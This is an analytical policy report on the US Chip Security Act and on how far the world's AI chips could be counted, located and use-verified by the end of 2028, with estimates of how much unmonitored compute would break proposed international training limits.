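*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the House defence bill in June, sets out the Act in detail. Negotiators may have changed some of the wording since. For example, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act.

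Huizenga's text applies to AI chips and computers that already fall under US export controls, and to close equivalents. It leaves out ordinary processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and products not designed or marketed for data centres. The duty applies when someone exports a chip, sends it on to another country, or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already in Malaysia would therefore be covered only once it moved or changed hands. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

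The Department of Commerce, which includes BIS, could accept any of four kinds of check:

| Check | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Periodic visits or inventories at the approved site | Chips can move between visits |
| Company statement | A trusted company periodically confirms that it can account for all its chips | Depends on the company's honesty and record-keeping |
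| Ping-based location verification | A trusted server times the chip's replies | The chip has to be online and its key secure |
| Another method | Commerce decides that the method gives "significant confidence" | Depends on what Commerce accepts |

The company statement that the text calls an "attestation" is a promise from a person or firm, not a message signed by the chip. A US company would have to certify that it continuously controlled the operation, repair and disposal of the chips. Commerce could also trust a foreign company it considered reliable.

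The required check could vary by region and by company. For instance, Commerce might accept a written statement from Microsoft for a data centre in Malaysia but demand pings from a little-known cloud company nearby. This would put the strictest checks on the riskiest buyers, but it would give large companies a reason to lobby for the easiest option.

None of the four checks would show who was using a chip or what it was computing. According to McGuire, the defence bill would separately make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips, which would give a firmer legal basis to the kind of rule that took effect in November.

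Huizenga's text would not direct Commerce to require any location check that needs hardware changes, a kill switch, or a feature that stops chips working outside a set area. The Act would therefore rely on software, firmware and people, which suits a 2028 deadline. Tamper-proof meters and guarantee processors would need another law or a voluntary decision by chipmakers.

Commerce could also choose to keep a registry of exported chips, which could matter more for monitoring than the checks themselves. The registry would record the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and Commerce could require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Congress should make the registry compulsory, because it could later help to verify a treaty.

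### How the deadlines slipped

The bill has become less demanding since 2025. Congress.wiki reproduces the original text, which gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on chips before export. Comparing it with the committee version that Rehman quotes and Huizenga's June text shows what changed:

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days | One year | One year |
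| Accepted checks | Location verification | Audits, pings or others | Audits, company statements, pings or others |
| How strict the checks must be | Feasible and appropriate | As strict as practicable | In line with Commerce's own recommendations |
| Duty to report failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year | Optional |
| Study of stronger checks | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
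| If the study favours stronger checks | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The March version would have required Commerce to secure chips "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June version, Commerce would first write a report recommending checks that are effective, feasible and affordable, and would then have to do only what the report recommended. An administration that disliked pings could recommend audits and company statements for most buyers and still comply with the law.

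It is also a serious weakness that the reporting duty is optional. If a chip stops replying and nobody has to tell BIS, BIS may never investigate. Commerce could still include the duty in its final rule.

If the president signed the Act on 31 December 2026 with the June deadlines unchanged, the timetable would be:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce recommends checks to Congress | Late July 2027 |
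| Commerce proposes rules | Late September 2027 |
| Final rule, and first checks required | End of December 2027 |
| Study of stronger checks | End of December 2028 |
| Commerce can require stronger checks | End of December 2030 |

The first checks could therefore be in use for about a year before the end of 2028, but the stronger ones would probably come too late. Rehman points out that these dates are the latest allowed and urges Americans to press Commerce to act sooner. Under the original 180-day deadline, the first checks would have been due by the end of June 2027.

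Rehman also objects to the word "periodic" in the description of audits. If a company knows when auditors are coming, it can bring chips back for the day. The word doesn't rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could fix this in its rule without going back to Congress.

### Can companies do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the November interview with MIT Technology Review in which he recalled this.

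Foster's account is second-hand, and he wants the bill to pass. Nvidia never put the statement in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked about it. But the location software that Nvidia described to Reuters in 2025 supports him on one point, that such a tool can exist.

The association has a stronger case on "untested". A demonstration on a few H100s doesn't show how often a system covering millions of chips would raise false alarms, or how well it would work against a determined smuggler. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* similarly calls location verification unreliable and ineffective at scale. But the June version as a whole is hard to call "infeasible", because a company could comply through audits that Nvidia already carries out for some customers.

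The industry is also divided. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that a group of companies wrote in June to support the bill and rejected the claim that it would hurt American sales abroad. Supporters think tracking would make it safer to sell chips to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. Huizenga's text would have Commerce recommend where it could relax export controls for chips with approved checks.

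Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. This proposal is much closer to the expiring licences researchers have proposed, and the industry's objections to it would be harder to dismiss than those to a location check.

### Beijing's objections

China objects to the US chip bills as a whole. In July, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, accused the United States of politicising trade and technology and warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The quoted statement didn't mention tracking features.

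Beijing has objected to chip features such as location tracking. When China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about backdoors in July 2025, it referred to US lawmakers' calls for such tracking.

The Act could revive this dispute. Its June text covers chips exported to any foreign country, so it seems to include H200s that Nvidia sold legally to Chinese customers. Beijing would then have to decide whether to let data centres in China run software that reports to an American company. It might prefer audits, but it would have reason to refuse American auditors too.

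China's bargaining position depends on how badly its companies need US chips. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports the Act, quotes McGuire's estimate that the best US AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. A gap that large would give Chinese companies a strong reason to accept tracked chips, and smugglers a strong reason to supply untracked ones.

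### What companies already have to report

The United States briefly planned a much broader reporting system. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked, also required the government to collect reports from anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. Owners would have reported each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Developers would also have reported training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

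The US requirements described earlier, such as export records and the November rule, apply mainly to exports. California's SB 53 (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require an inventory of chips.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring developers to report compute. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training. The imagined data centre with 20,000 H100s would pass that threshold in about a week. The rule covers models offered in the EU wherever the developer trained them, so it applies to American and Chinese companies. But the developer calculates the figure itself, and the Commission does not get a list of the chips involved.

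Separately, the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to report their energy use and other details every year. About 390 H100s in eight-chip servers would reach that level, so the rule covers sites far below the 10-megawatt limit of satellite detection. But the reports don't separate AI chips from other equipment, and data centres used only for defence or civil protection are exempt.

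China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to file many public AI services with the authorities. The filings focus on training data and the content a model is allowed to generate, and the rules set no compute threshold. They would not cover a company that trained a large model only for its own use.

The EU knows the size of some training runs, BIS knows where sellers shipped some chips, and European energy officials know how much power many buildings use. But none of their rules requires a company to identify the chips and building used for a particular training run. A domestic regulator would need that information to verify how chips are used.

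### The July letter and a pilot data centre

In a July 2026 letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for tools to control the pace of automated AI research. The letter is unusual evidence of what the industry might accept, because many of the signatories would have to work under the controls. But employees can't commit their companies to opening a data centre to inspectors.

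The Institute for Progress followed the letter with more specific proposals for a consortium to develop verification technology, sites for testing it, and a pilot data centre whose use outsiders could verify. These would address the lack of large-scale tests. At a test site, independent teams could try to defeat a network tap or power meter before any government relied on it. A pilot data centre could show whether taps, meters and re-running work together on real jobs without slowing the chips too much.

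A pilot needn't be very large. Twenty racks at $3 million each would cost $60 million, and monitoring equipment, at Cankaya's upper limit of 10% of that, would add at most $6 million. Using racks a company or government already owns would avoid most of the cost. But a pilot of that size would not show how well the equipment works across tens of thousands of chips.

The government-funded team trying to break Lucid Computing's equipment already does much of what a test site would do, but for only one company's product. The Chip Security Act could also lead to more research. Huizenga's text requires Commerce to identify and support work on stronger checks where necessary, though it doesn't set aside any money for this.

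### What the United States and China would have to agree

The Chip Security Act would help the United States monitor chips abroad, but it would give China no information about chips in America. An agreement between the two countries would have to give each of them information about the other's chips. The most detailed proposal is MIRI's draft treaty (Scher et al., 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence until it could proceed safely.

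The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit so low that the imagined data centre would reach it in about 17 hours. Countries would declare their AI chips and move all but the smallest groups of them to monitored sites. Groups of up to 16 H100s could stay where they were, because even 16 would need about two and a half years to reach the limit at 40% of peak speed.

Inspectors could monitor and guard chips more easily if they were gathered into a few hundred large sites instead of spread across tens of thousands of small ones. But gathering them would be very disruptive, because universities, hospitals and small companies would have to move their servers or give them up, and then use the chips remotely. A less ambitious agreement could leave chips in place and cover only large data centres, but governments would have to accept more hidden compute.

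The burden would also be unequal. At the end of 2025, the five US hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies about 1.1 million. If both sides gathered those chips in sites of 100,000 each, China could inspect about 140 American-owned sites and the United States about 11 Chinese ones, so American companies would have many more secrets at risk. But China would have to trust the US list for far more compute, and the United States would worry more about chips missing from China's list.

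Any version would also need a shared definition of a violation, access to chip factories, a way to investigate suspicious sites, and an agreed response when a check fails. Agreeing on that response is partly a political problem. If a power meter raised a false alarm, one government might demand immediate access and the other might see the demand as spying. The governments would need to settle in advance how long an owner had to explain the reading, who could enter the site, and whether the chips had to stop running in the meantime.

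The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI before, but on much easier subjects that did not require either country to open a data centre to inspection. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI's risks. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Scientists have gone further in unofficial talks. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, Chinese and Western researchers in the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for international funding for verification research. Joint research could begin before a treaty, because the two sides could test a tap or an audit computer on a harmless model. It would also give each side some experience with equipment the other had helped design.

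### Secrecy, surveillance, sovereignty and cost

Companies and governments fear that monitoring will expose their secrets. This risk is fairly small for export controls, because a location check reveals where a chip is and perhaps who uses it, but not the model's weights or the customers' data. Huizenga's text would require Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger checks. Verifying how chips are used is harder, because someone or something has to examine the computation. Hashes and sealed audit rooms could limit what a rival learns, but they need much more testing before a developer could rely on them to protect its best model.

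The fear of surveillance has a well-known precedent in the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. It encrypted phone calls but left the authorities a way to listen in. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, an AT&T researcher exposed a serious design flaw in 1994, and only one commercial phone used the chip. The comparison is persuasive against a remote off-switch, since an attacker who gained control of it could disable whole data centres. It is weaker against a ping, which gives nobody access to the data on a chip. Location software could still have security flaws, so outsiders should be able to inspect it.

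Sovereignty is a concern for US partners as well as for China. Some countries restrict the transfer of data abroad, and Huizenga's text would have Commerce explain how its rules apply in those countries and allow flexibility. Local auditors or landmark servers run by several countries would reduce dependence on the US government. China is unlikely to accept even these arrangements unless it can check American compute in return, which would require a separate agreement because the Act exempts chips inside the United States.

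For chipmakers, the main potential cost is lost sales. The software is cheap, but foreign buyers might choose chips without tracking if good ones were available. Huizenga's text would let Commerce waive the requirements only if three conditions all held: the requirements placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, they conflicted with national security, and Commerce's other export powers had failed to deal with a large enough supply of untracked foreign chips. Commerce would have to send Congress its figures at least 30 days before a waiver. Huawei's small output makes a waiver hard to justify today.

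## What share of AI compute could be monitored by the end of 2028?

Researchers have published current figures for two of the three levels of monitoring. For counting, Koopmanschap and Barten use ownership data that name an owner for 78% of the compute sold by the end of 2025. For location, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of running compute, with a range of 30 to 79%. Nobody has published a share for use verification, but for an outside monitor it must be close to zero.

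There also seems to be no published forecast of these shares for 2028 that explains its method. The 2028 figures below are therefore calculated from stated assumptions and would change if those assumptions did.

### How solid are today's figures?

A rough check gives a share close to Epoch AI's 46%. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. The five largest hold 4.85 million H100-equivalents and draw 4.4 gigawatts, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. At that rate, all 99 sites would hold about 17 million, which is 41% of the 42 million that are probably running. The check isn't independent, since Epoch AI also estimated the figures for each site, but it shows that the numbers are roughly consistent.

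The database has to grow quickly to keep covering the same share of the world's AI compute. It grew from 86 sites in mid-September to 99 in early December, but its coverage rose only from 44% to 46%. If the world's stock of AI compute doubles every nine months, that stock grew by about a fifth over the same period.

Coverage is weakest in China. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. To balance its coverage, Epoch AI already accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States, so a lower size limit alone wouldn't close the gap.

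Ownership of AI chips may become harder to trace if it spreads from a few well-documented companies to many others. According to Epoch AI's notes on its method, Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026. Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google, but Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

### How soon would new chips dominate?

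A rule for new chips covers more of the stock every month. Suppose the stock doubles every *T* months and nobody retires any chips. Then *m* months before the end of 2028, the stock was 2^(−m/T) of its final size, and everything sold since then is new:

share of new chips = 1 − 2^(−m/T)

| Rule starts | m | Share of compute sold, 9-month doubling | Share of compute sold, 12-month doubling | Share of compute running, 9-month doubling |
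|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 24 | 84% | 75% | 80% |
| July 2027 | 18 | 75% | 65% | 69% |
| January 2028 | 12 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| July 2028 | 6 | 37% | 29% | 21% |

The last column allows three months for installation, so it leaves out chips sold after September 2028. This delay matters most for rules that start late. A rule that began in July 2028 would apply to more than a third of the chips sold by December, but to only a fifth of the chips running by then.

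Sales from late 2025 can be used to test the formula. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip suppliers, puts fourth-quarter sales at about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, or 23% of the 20 million sold by the end of the year. The formula predicts 21% if the stock doubles every nine months. The stock tripled in 2025, which is a doubling every 7.6 months, and at that rate the formula predicts 24%. Voronoi measures compute in the same way as Epoch AI and may use the same data, so this tests the formula more than the data.

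The doubling time is less certain. According to Epoch AI, total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project forecast that capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year, doubling roughly every ten months, and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. A doubling time of twelve months is a cautious assumption, but growth could be even slower. If spending stops rising after 2026, chips sold in 2028 will make up about 37% of the stock at the end of that year, rather than 50 or 60%.

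Retired chips hardly affect the result. Scrapping every chip sold by the end of 2024 would remove less than 3% of the stock of 265 million in the middle growth path described earlier.

Fast growth means that monitoring only new chips would soon cover a large share of AI compute, but it also quickly makes an inventory of old chips out of date. A perfect register of everything sold by the end of 2026 would list about 53 million H100-equivalents, only a fifth of the 265 million projected for the end of 2028.

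### What would the export rule reach?

If the president signs the Chip Security Act this month and Commerce uses all the time allowed, the first checks on exported chips will start at the end of December 2027. If the world's stock of AI compute doubles every nine months, chips sold after that date would make up 60% of it by the end of 2028, but the rule would apply only to those that are exported.

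Suppose that part is 20 to 25% of new compute:

60% × 20% = 12%
60% × 25% = 15%

The rule would therefore cover 12 to 15% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2028. The share would be 10 to 13% if the doubling time is 12 months, and 7 to 9% if spending stops growing.

The assumption of 20 to 25% is reasonable but a little high. Countries other than the United States and China account for about 18% of the compute added since 2022, according to Epoch AI's figures. Europe 2031 projects that Europe's share of the world's compute will rise from about 5% now to 8% in 2028, and that other countries will hold around 11% by the end of the decade. For a region's share of total compute to rise, its share of new chips must be larger than its share of existing ones. Legal sales to China would also count as exports.

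The figure could be much lower. In an earlier version of its forecast, Europe 2031 reported that the AI Futures Project put only about 2% of 2026 compute outside the United States and China. If 2% of new chips went abroad, the rule would reach about 1% of the world's compute. The 2% estimate looks too pessimistic, though, since Europe alone seems to have more than twice that share.

Allowing for installation time, 10 to 13% of the compute running in December 2028 would be under the rule. Not all of it would count as located, because Commerce could accept a written statement from a trusted company without anyone checking the site. American companies operate about 48% of data centre projects abroad, weighted by investment. If Commerce accepted statements from all of them about their own chips, the located share would fall to 5 to 7%.

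A firmware update could extend the checks to chips sold before the rule began. These make up the other 40% of the stock, and Nvidia could update only its own chips, about 60% of them. Some of the new coverage would require rules that Congress hasn't proposed:

| Chips covered at the end of 2028 | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|
| New exported chips of all makes | 12–15% |
| Also older Nvidia chips abroad | 17–21% |
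| Also all other older Nvidia chips | 36–39% |
| Also all other new Nvidia chips | About 65% |

Most of the gain comes from Nvidia chips inside the United States, which the Act exempts. The table's figures also depend on the assumptions that Nvidia keeps its present share and that every owner installs the update. Well under 1% of the world's compute is enrolled in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service today, so getting near these figures would take a legal requirement or strong commercial pressure.

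### Could crews fit a million racks?

Firmware can help identify and locate chips, but a rival state would want separate equipment to check how they are used. Even a design meant for existing machines, such as Cankaya's, needs somebody to install it.

Suppose governments want to monitor 200 million H100-equivalents, about three-quarters of a 265 million stock, and have 18 months from July 2027. If an average rack holds 200:

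200 million ÷ 200 = 1 million racks
1 million ÷ 548 days ≈ 1,800 racks a day

That is almost 13,000 racks a week. Jon Peddie Research's *AI processor sales are moving all the needles* reports that Nvidia delivered just over 1,000 racks a week in one quarter of 2025. If all of Nvidia's roughly 6 million AI chips for 2026 went into racks of 72, they would fill about 1,600 racks a week. Installers would have to work at eight times that rate.

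The number of racks depends heavily on which chips are in them:

| Contents of each rack | H100-equivalents per rack | Racks needed for 200 million | Racks a day for 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four eight-chip H100 servers | 32 | 6.3 million | 11,400 |
| 72 Blackwell chips | 180 | 1.1 million | 2,000 |
| The assumed average | 200 | 1 million | 1,800 |
| 72 average Nvidia chips from 2026 | 275 | 730,000 | 1,300 |
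| 72 Rubin chips | About 500 | 400,000 | 730 |

The figure for Rubin is an inference. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 6 million chips this year to provide 23 million H100-equivalents. If 1.63 million of them are Rubins, as Nomura predicts, and the rest are Blackwells, each Rubin must be equivalent to about seven H100s. Google's chips are closer to Blackwell in computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a total of 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per chip.

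The figure of 200 per rack is about right for the machines of 2025 and 2026 but too low for those of 2028. The number of racks to monitor is probably closer to half a million than a million. Monitoring the oldest machines would cover the least compute per rack. About 4.3 million Hopper chips, at 32 to a rack, would fill about 134,000 racks but provide less than 2% of the world's compute in 2028.

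Installing monitoring equipment during rack assembly could also avoid most retrofits. In the 265 million case, the stock will be around 80 million H100-equivalents in mid-2027, and another 185 million will arrive over the next 18 months. If every new rack came with monitoring equipment, crews would need to retrofit only 15 million to reach 200 million. At 200 H100-equivalents per rack, that is 75,000 racks, or about 140 a day.

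Starting in January 2028 would make the task much harder. New racks would then supply only about 143 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, leaving 57 million to come from retrofits. Crews would need to retrofit almost 800 racks a day.

Some equipment can serve several racks. If chips are in groups of a few hundred, a tap on a group's outer link would cover about four 72-chip racks, so half a million racks might need around 125,000 taps. Power meters could cover a whole site. But each site would also need an audit room, and both governments would want to watch the installation.

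Money would be a serious constraint at Cankaya's upper cost limit of 10% of the price of a rack. For a million racks at $3 million each, that would add $300 billion. The preferred limit of 1% would add $30 billion, which is small compared with the nearly $1 trillion spent each year on AI chips and data centres.

The lack of a finished product is a bigger obstacle than labour or money. A factory can't add a tap to every rack in July 2027 if engineers are still deciding what the tap should record. Fitting taps to half of the racks sold from July 2028 is a more plausible target for a determined effort, but it assumes successful trials in 2027. The racks with taps would provide about 10% of the compute running at the end of 2028.

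### Four ways it could go

The next table combines these calculations. Counted shares are out of all compute sold by the end of 2028, while located and use-verified shares are out of compute that is running. The ranges are based on judgements about plausible inputs and are not statistical confidence intervals.

| Arrangement | Monitor | Counted | Located | Use-verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Present practice | Public researchers | 70–90% | 30–80% | About 0% |
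| (b) Export rule from the end of 2027 | US Commerce Department | 7–15% | 3–13% | 0% |
| (c) All large US companies take part | US government | 65–85% | 60–75% | 20–50% |
| (d) US–China agreement with inspectors | Inspectors from both countries | 75–95% | 70–85% | 0–50% |

The export rule looks worse than present practice only because its row leaves out what Commerce can learn from other sources, such as Epoch AI's database. The rule would provide better evidence than researchers do, but about far fewer chips.

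Under **present practice**, the share of AI compute that is counted could rise from 78% today to 90% if researchers trace many of the smaller owners, or fall to 70% if those owners keep gaining on the hyperscalers. For location, the table uses Epoch AI's current range for 2028 as well, assuming that researchers keep up with construction.

The rapid growth of the largest sites should make AI compute easier for researchers to track. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, so the largest sites are growing faster than the total stock of AI compute. The five largest sites already hold about 12% of the compute in operation. Epoch AI also tracks sites under construction, which gives it an early view of some of the compute due in 2027 and 2028. The share that could be monitored by the end of 2028 depends most on how much compute is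 in ordinary data centres too small or obscure for researchers to notice.

The lower limits for the export rule come from the case in which spending stops growing, and the upper limits assume a nine-month doubling time and a 25% export share. The share of chips sent abroad affects the counted result most, while Commerce's willingness to accept company statements affects the located result most. Starting the rule six months earlier would raise its reach from 12 to 15% of compute sold to 15 to 19%, so an early start would help less than covering chips inside the United States.

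**Large US companies.** The hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute grew from 63% to 71% over the two years covered by Epoch AI's data. If it kept growing at that pace for another three years, it would reach about 85%. If it fell back towards its 2024 level, it would be about 65%. This share affects the estimates for counting and location more than any other input. The range for located compute assumes that the government checks sites holding 90% of the compute that companies declare.

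Use verification here would rely mainly on company records, backed by inspections and legal penalties for lying. The five leading AI developers used 38 to 51% of running compute at the end of 2025, and the table uses roughly 50% as the upper limit. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud companies they rent from opened their records, the government could check about 20%.

That lower limit could be too low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year and that Anthropic's is probably growing even faster, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If both companies kept outgrowing the total by the same margin for three more years, their combined share would more than double, to around half of the world's AI compute. A government could then check the use of that half by auditing the two developers and a handful of cloud companies.

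**An agreement between the United States and China.** The fourth row assumes that both countries have declared their chips and that inspectors begin work by January 2028. About 82% of the compute added since 2022 went to the two countries. Including the sites that American companies run elsewhere would bring this to roughly 90%, if the host countries agreed. The upper limit of 95% assumes some other countries join, and the lower limit of 75% allows for up to 5% of the world's compute being undeclared.

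The size of the smallest group of chips that must be declared makes little difference to these shares. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, covers groups with more than 16 H100-equivalents of either computing power or memory. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, two other proposals start regulating at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 50 and 500 H100s at 8-bit precision. If each of the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts held 500 H100-equivalents, together they would hold 5 to 15 million, or 2 to 6% of a stock of 265 million. That is probably too high, because many of them have no AI chips.

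Inspectors could probably visit enough sites in a year to cover 80% of AI compute. If the average site held 500,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, that share would fit in about 420 sites, and twenty teams spending a week at each would finish in about five months. The average site in Epoch AI's database today holds under 200,000, and at that size the same teams would need about a year.

Use verification depends far more on which records inspectors may read. Without access to company records, inspectors would depend on new equipment, which could cover perhaps 10% of running compute by the end of 2028 and might cover none. With full access to the five leading developers and their cloud providers, they could reach the same 50% as a domestic regulator, though they would have less reason than the regulator to trust the records.

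Letting inspectors into China's AI companies would add little to any of these worldwide percentages, because forecasts of China's share of the world's compute in 2028 range from about 1% to 7%. The US government could therefore reach the top of every range in the third row without monitoring any chips in China.

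## How much unmonitored compute would be too much?

Monitoring 99% of the world's AI compute could still leave a large amount unmonitored. If the world's stock reaches 200 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1% would be 2 million. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million for all its research, training and chatbot traffic, which was 10 to 15% of the AI compute then running, according to Epoch AI.

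For this reason, MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share. It also matters who holds them. Two million chips spread over thousands of universities and small companies would worry a government much less than the same number under a rival's control.

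### What 10,000 chips can train

Suppose someone runs 10,000 unmonitored H100s for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is for 16-bit precision. At the 8-bit precision used in earlier examples, the total would double.

That is enough to train a model that was at the frontier not long ago. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though the two OpenAI figures are estimates.

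The largest training runs are now far bigger. Grok 4, the largest that Epoch AI lists, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the 10,000 chips four years. Developers have published little about their 2026 runs. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models, but it quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP. A run that size would need about 290,000 H100s for 100 days. The missing 2 million chips could complete almost seven such runs in that time.

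Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If the largest training run grows at that pace from 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, it will reach 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028. That would be about 700 times what the 10,000 chips could do in 100 days.

### The limits in proposed agreements

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set compute limits. MIRI's is the strictest and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* comes next. The two most permissive are *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, both from 2025. The last two columns of this table use the same speed, 100 days and stock of 200 million as above:

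| Proposal | Training runs it bans | Where oversight starts | H100s needed to break the ban | Coverage needed to rule that out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP, or 16 H100s | 290 | 99.9999% |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Not set | 2,900 | 99.999% |
| *A Narrow Path* | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 290,000 | 99.9% |
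| *Keep the Future Human* | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 290,000 | 99.9% |

Nobody can measure coverage that precisely. The last column also assumes the worst case, in which one violator controls every unmonitored chip. A workable agreement would only require showing that no company or state could secretly bring enough of those chips together.

Enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP looks possible. A violator would need 29 sites of 10,000 H100s, each about the size at which satellites start to miss data centres. To exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a violator would need only 290 H100s, which would fit in about nine racks, or 40 if they were willing to wait two years.

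The two permissive proposals also cap the speed of any one cluster at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in *A Narrow Path* and 10²⁰ in *Keep the Future Human*. At 40% use, a cluster at the lower cap would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and one at the higher cap about 290 days.

A lower limit also gives the monitor more legitimate projects to examine. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that developers will have released 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10²⁵. Its data cover only notable models, so the true numbers could be higher.

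### The same capability for less compute

A fixed limit weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Estimates of how quickly this happens vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found that training efficiency improves two- to sixfold each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of three- to sixtyfold across several studies.

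*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability score, which rises with the logarithm of training compute. Multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) adds 0.168 points, while better methods add 0.297 points a year without any extra compute. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of:

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The same calculation for three separate families of models gave anything from no improvement to fiftyfold. For models at the frontier, the central estimate was ninefold. Over the two years to the end of 2028, the choice of rate makes an enormous difference:

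| Yearly reduction in compute | Compute needed in late 2028 for what takes 10²⁷ FLOP now | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8,000 |
| 9-fold | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,600 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 80 |

At the sixfold rate, a run that takes 290,000 chips today would fit in a single site too small for satellites to find reliably.

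Small projects may not benefit this much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. If later gains follow the same pattern, a secret project with little compute would get less from them than a large company. However, this result relies on extrapolating from smaller experiments.

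Researchers have measured the trend on frontier models, so there is little doubt that it exists. Compute and capability can be only loosely related. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI used more than seven times the compute estimated for GPT-5 on Grok 4, yet evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improved methods.

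### Training spread over distant sites

The second trend would let a developer avoid large sites. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes, so they exchange data much less often. They can also compress this data. In theory, an internet connection of less than 100 megabits per second is enough, compared with the 400 gigabits or more that is standard inside a data centre.

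Companies already split frontier training runs between large sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. But large clusters are hard to hide, so splitting a run between them helps a secret project less than training over ordinary connections would.

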